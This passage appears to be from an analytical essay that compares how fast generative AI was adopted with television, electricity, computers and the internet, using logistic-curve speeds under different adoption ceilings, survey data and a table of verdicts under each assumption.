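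If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 1990, its adoption would have looked slow. Very few homes had a computer and a modem, so the program could have spread only as fast as people bought them.

All the technologies in the comparison relied partly on existing infrastructure. Television sets plugged into sockets installed for lamps, and early internet users connected over telephone lines. AI is unusual in how much was already in place, because many users already owned a device that could run it, while television viewers still had to buy a set.

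We can treat this inheritance consistently in two ways. One is to count a chatbot as a new use for phones and networks, and compare it with other things people could start using on a device they already owned. By that comparison, ChatGPT was among the fastest to be adopted, but Threads was faster.

The other way is to treat AI as a complete system that includes its chips, data centres and power supply. The speed of adoption then depends on how fast companies can build these, and the supply of AI chips, although growing extremely quickly, has not grown faster than the output of integrated circuits did in their early years. It is also hard to justify measuring adoption from 2022, because much of the system existed before then.

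Comparing ChatGPT with the whole electricity system of the 1880s includes the time it took to build power stations and wires, but leaves out the time it took to build the internet.

Epoch AI mentions an extreme case of inherited networks. Google reportedly used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to help run its search engine for billions of people before chatbots became popular. If that counts as adopting AI, AI spread faster than almost anything in history, and most of its users never noticed. Google had changed part of a service they already used, so they never decided to adopt it.

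### How high the ceiling is

Comparing the steepness of S-curves, instead of the years taken to reach a given percentage, requires another assumption about where AI adoption will level off, because the fitted speed depends on that unknown ceiling.

St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reported that 54.6 percent of working-age adults used AI in August 2025, up from 44.6 percent a year earlier. With one year between the two surveys, the speed b of a logistic curve with ceiling K is:

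b = ln(54.6 / (K - 54.6)) - ln(44.6 / (K - 44.6))

If the ceiling K is 65 percent, the speed b is 1.66 - 0.78, or 0.88 a year. If K is 95 percent, b is 0.30 + 0.12, or 0.42 a year. The lower ceiling roughly doubles the speed because a rise of ten points takes up half the remaining room under a ceiling of 65 percent but only a fifth under a ceiling of 95. The published paper gives 45 percent for late 2024, which would shorten the time between the surveys. That would raise both speeds, but the first would still be about twice the second.

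| | Speed per year | Climb from a tenth to nine tenths of ceiling | May 2026 | August 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 65% | 0.88 | 5.0 years | 59.2% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| Ceiling of 95% | 0.42 | 10.4 years | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.1% |
| Survey result | | | 61.8% | 60.8% | Not yet known |

The May 2026 survey matches the curve with the higher ceiling almost exactly, but the August survey fits the one with the lower ceiling much better. A curve with a ceiling of about 75 percent misses both surveys by less than 1.5 points, which sampling error could easily explain. By August 2027 the higher and lower curves will be nine points apart, so another year of surveys should rule out at least one of them.

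Whether AI's curve is steeper than television's also depends on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 95 percent, the Census Bureau's figures for American households with a television in 1950 and 1954 give a speed of about 0.65, which is between the two estimates for AI. Both AI estimates are well above the 0.16 for electric motors in factories, although that figure measures a share of power.

If AI adoption has a low ceiling, it looks faster by this measure because it has less distance to cover. A fad that reached 5 percent of people in six months and then stopped would have a very steep curve. Anyone who cites steepness as evidence of AI's importance therefore has to show that the ceiling is high.

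Neither curve fits AI's first two years. Both imply that more than a fifth of working-age Americans were using generative AI on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is impossible. Actual use must have risen much faster than either curve at first and then slowed. The usual S-curve starts with a long period of slow growth, which seems to have been mostly absent for AI. This is better evidence that AI's adoption was unusual than any speed estimated by fitting a curve.

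Surveys of people who don't use AI can help estimate the ceiling on adoption. Verasight found that 22 percent of American adults never used AI tools. Of these non-users, 48 percent said they had found no use for AI, 37 percent said they did not trust it, and only 3 percent mentioned cost. If none of them ever changed their minds, the ceiling would be 78 percent. According to The Next Web, the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of adults did not use chatbots and that 60 percent of those non-users were not interested. If the uninterested, about 31 percent of all adults, never changed their minds, the ceiling would be 69 percent.

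Both calculations probably set it too low. People who see no use for a technology may find one when it improves or when their friends and employers start using it. Many families in 1900 presumably saw little use for electricity, since there were few appliances to run on it. Falling prices removed a large obstacle to most earlier technologies, but they can do little to persuade AI's remaining non-users, who need a reason to use it. It is hard to predict when they will find one.

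Businesses may be closer to their ceiling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that firms in most of the seven countries it covers expected to use generative AI less over the next three years, with the largest expected falls in the United States, Britain and Germany. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to go from using no AI of any kind to using some. However, use by American firms was growing at the time. Even a pause would not show that adoption had reached its ceiling, since internet use at work was flat between 2001 and 2003, and household electricity stopped spreading for several years after 1929.

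### The verdict under each assumption

The table changes one assumption at a time. Unless a row states otherwise, the years run from the first mass-market product.

| Assumption | Comparison it allows | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Count working-age adults from ChatGPT | AI reached 45% in under 2 years. The internet took about 5 years to reach 40%, and the personal computer about 12. | Faster than any major earlier technology with good data |
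| Count workers from ChatGPT | AI reached 45% in 3.5 years. The internet reached 42% in 6, and the computer 46% in 12. | Faster than both |
| Count workers from the first usable product, with GPT-2 as AI's | AI reached 45% in 7 years. The internet reached 42% in 6, and the computer 46% in 16. | Level with the internet, faster than the computer |
| Count workers from the breakthrough | AI reached 45% in 14 years. The computer reached 46% in 22. | Faster than the computer, by a smaller margin |
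| Count people who pay for it themselves | About 3% of American consumers paid for AI after three and a half years. About 9% of households had a television after four. | Slower than television |
| Count firms | 24% of American employers used AI after almost four years. No matching figure exists for computers. | Undecided |
| Count the share of work | AI may take 5 to 10 years to go from 4% to 10% of working hours. Motors took 6 years to do the same in factory power. | Not clearly faster than motors |
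| Treat AI as a new use for existing devices | ChatGPT took about 2 months to reach 100 million users. Threads took 5 days. | Very fast, but not a record |
| Treat AI as a system that includes its chips | The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. The number of integrated circuits made grew threefold a year in the 1960s. | Not a record |
| Assume a ceiling of 65% of adults | AI's curve has a speed of 0.88 a year. Television's was about 0.65. | Steeper than television |
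| Assume a ceiling of 95% of adults | AI's curve has a speed of 0.42 a year. Television's was about 0.65. | Less steep than television |
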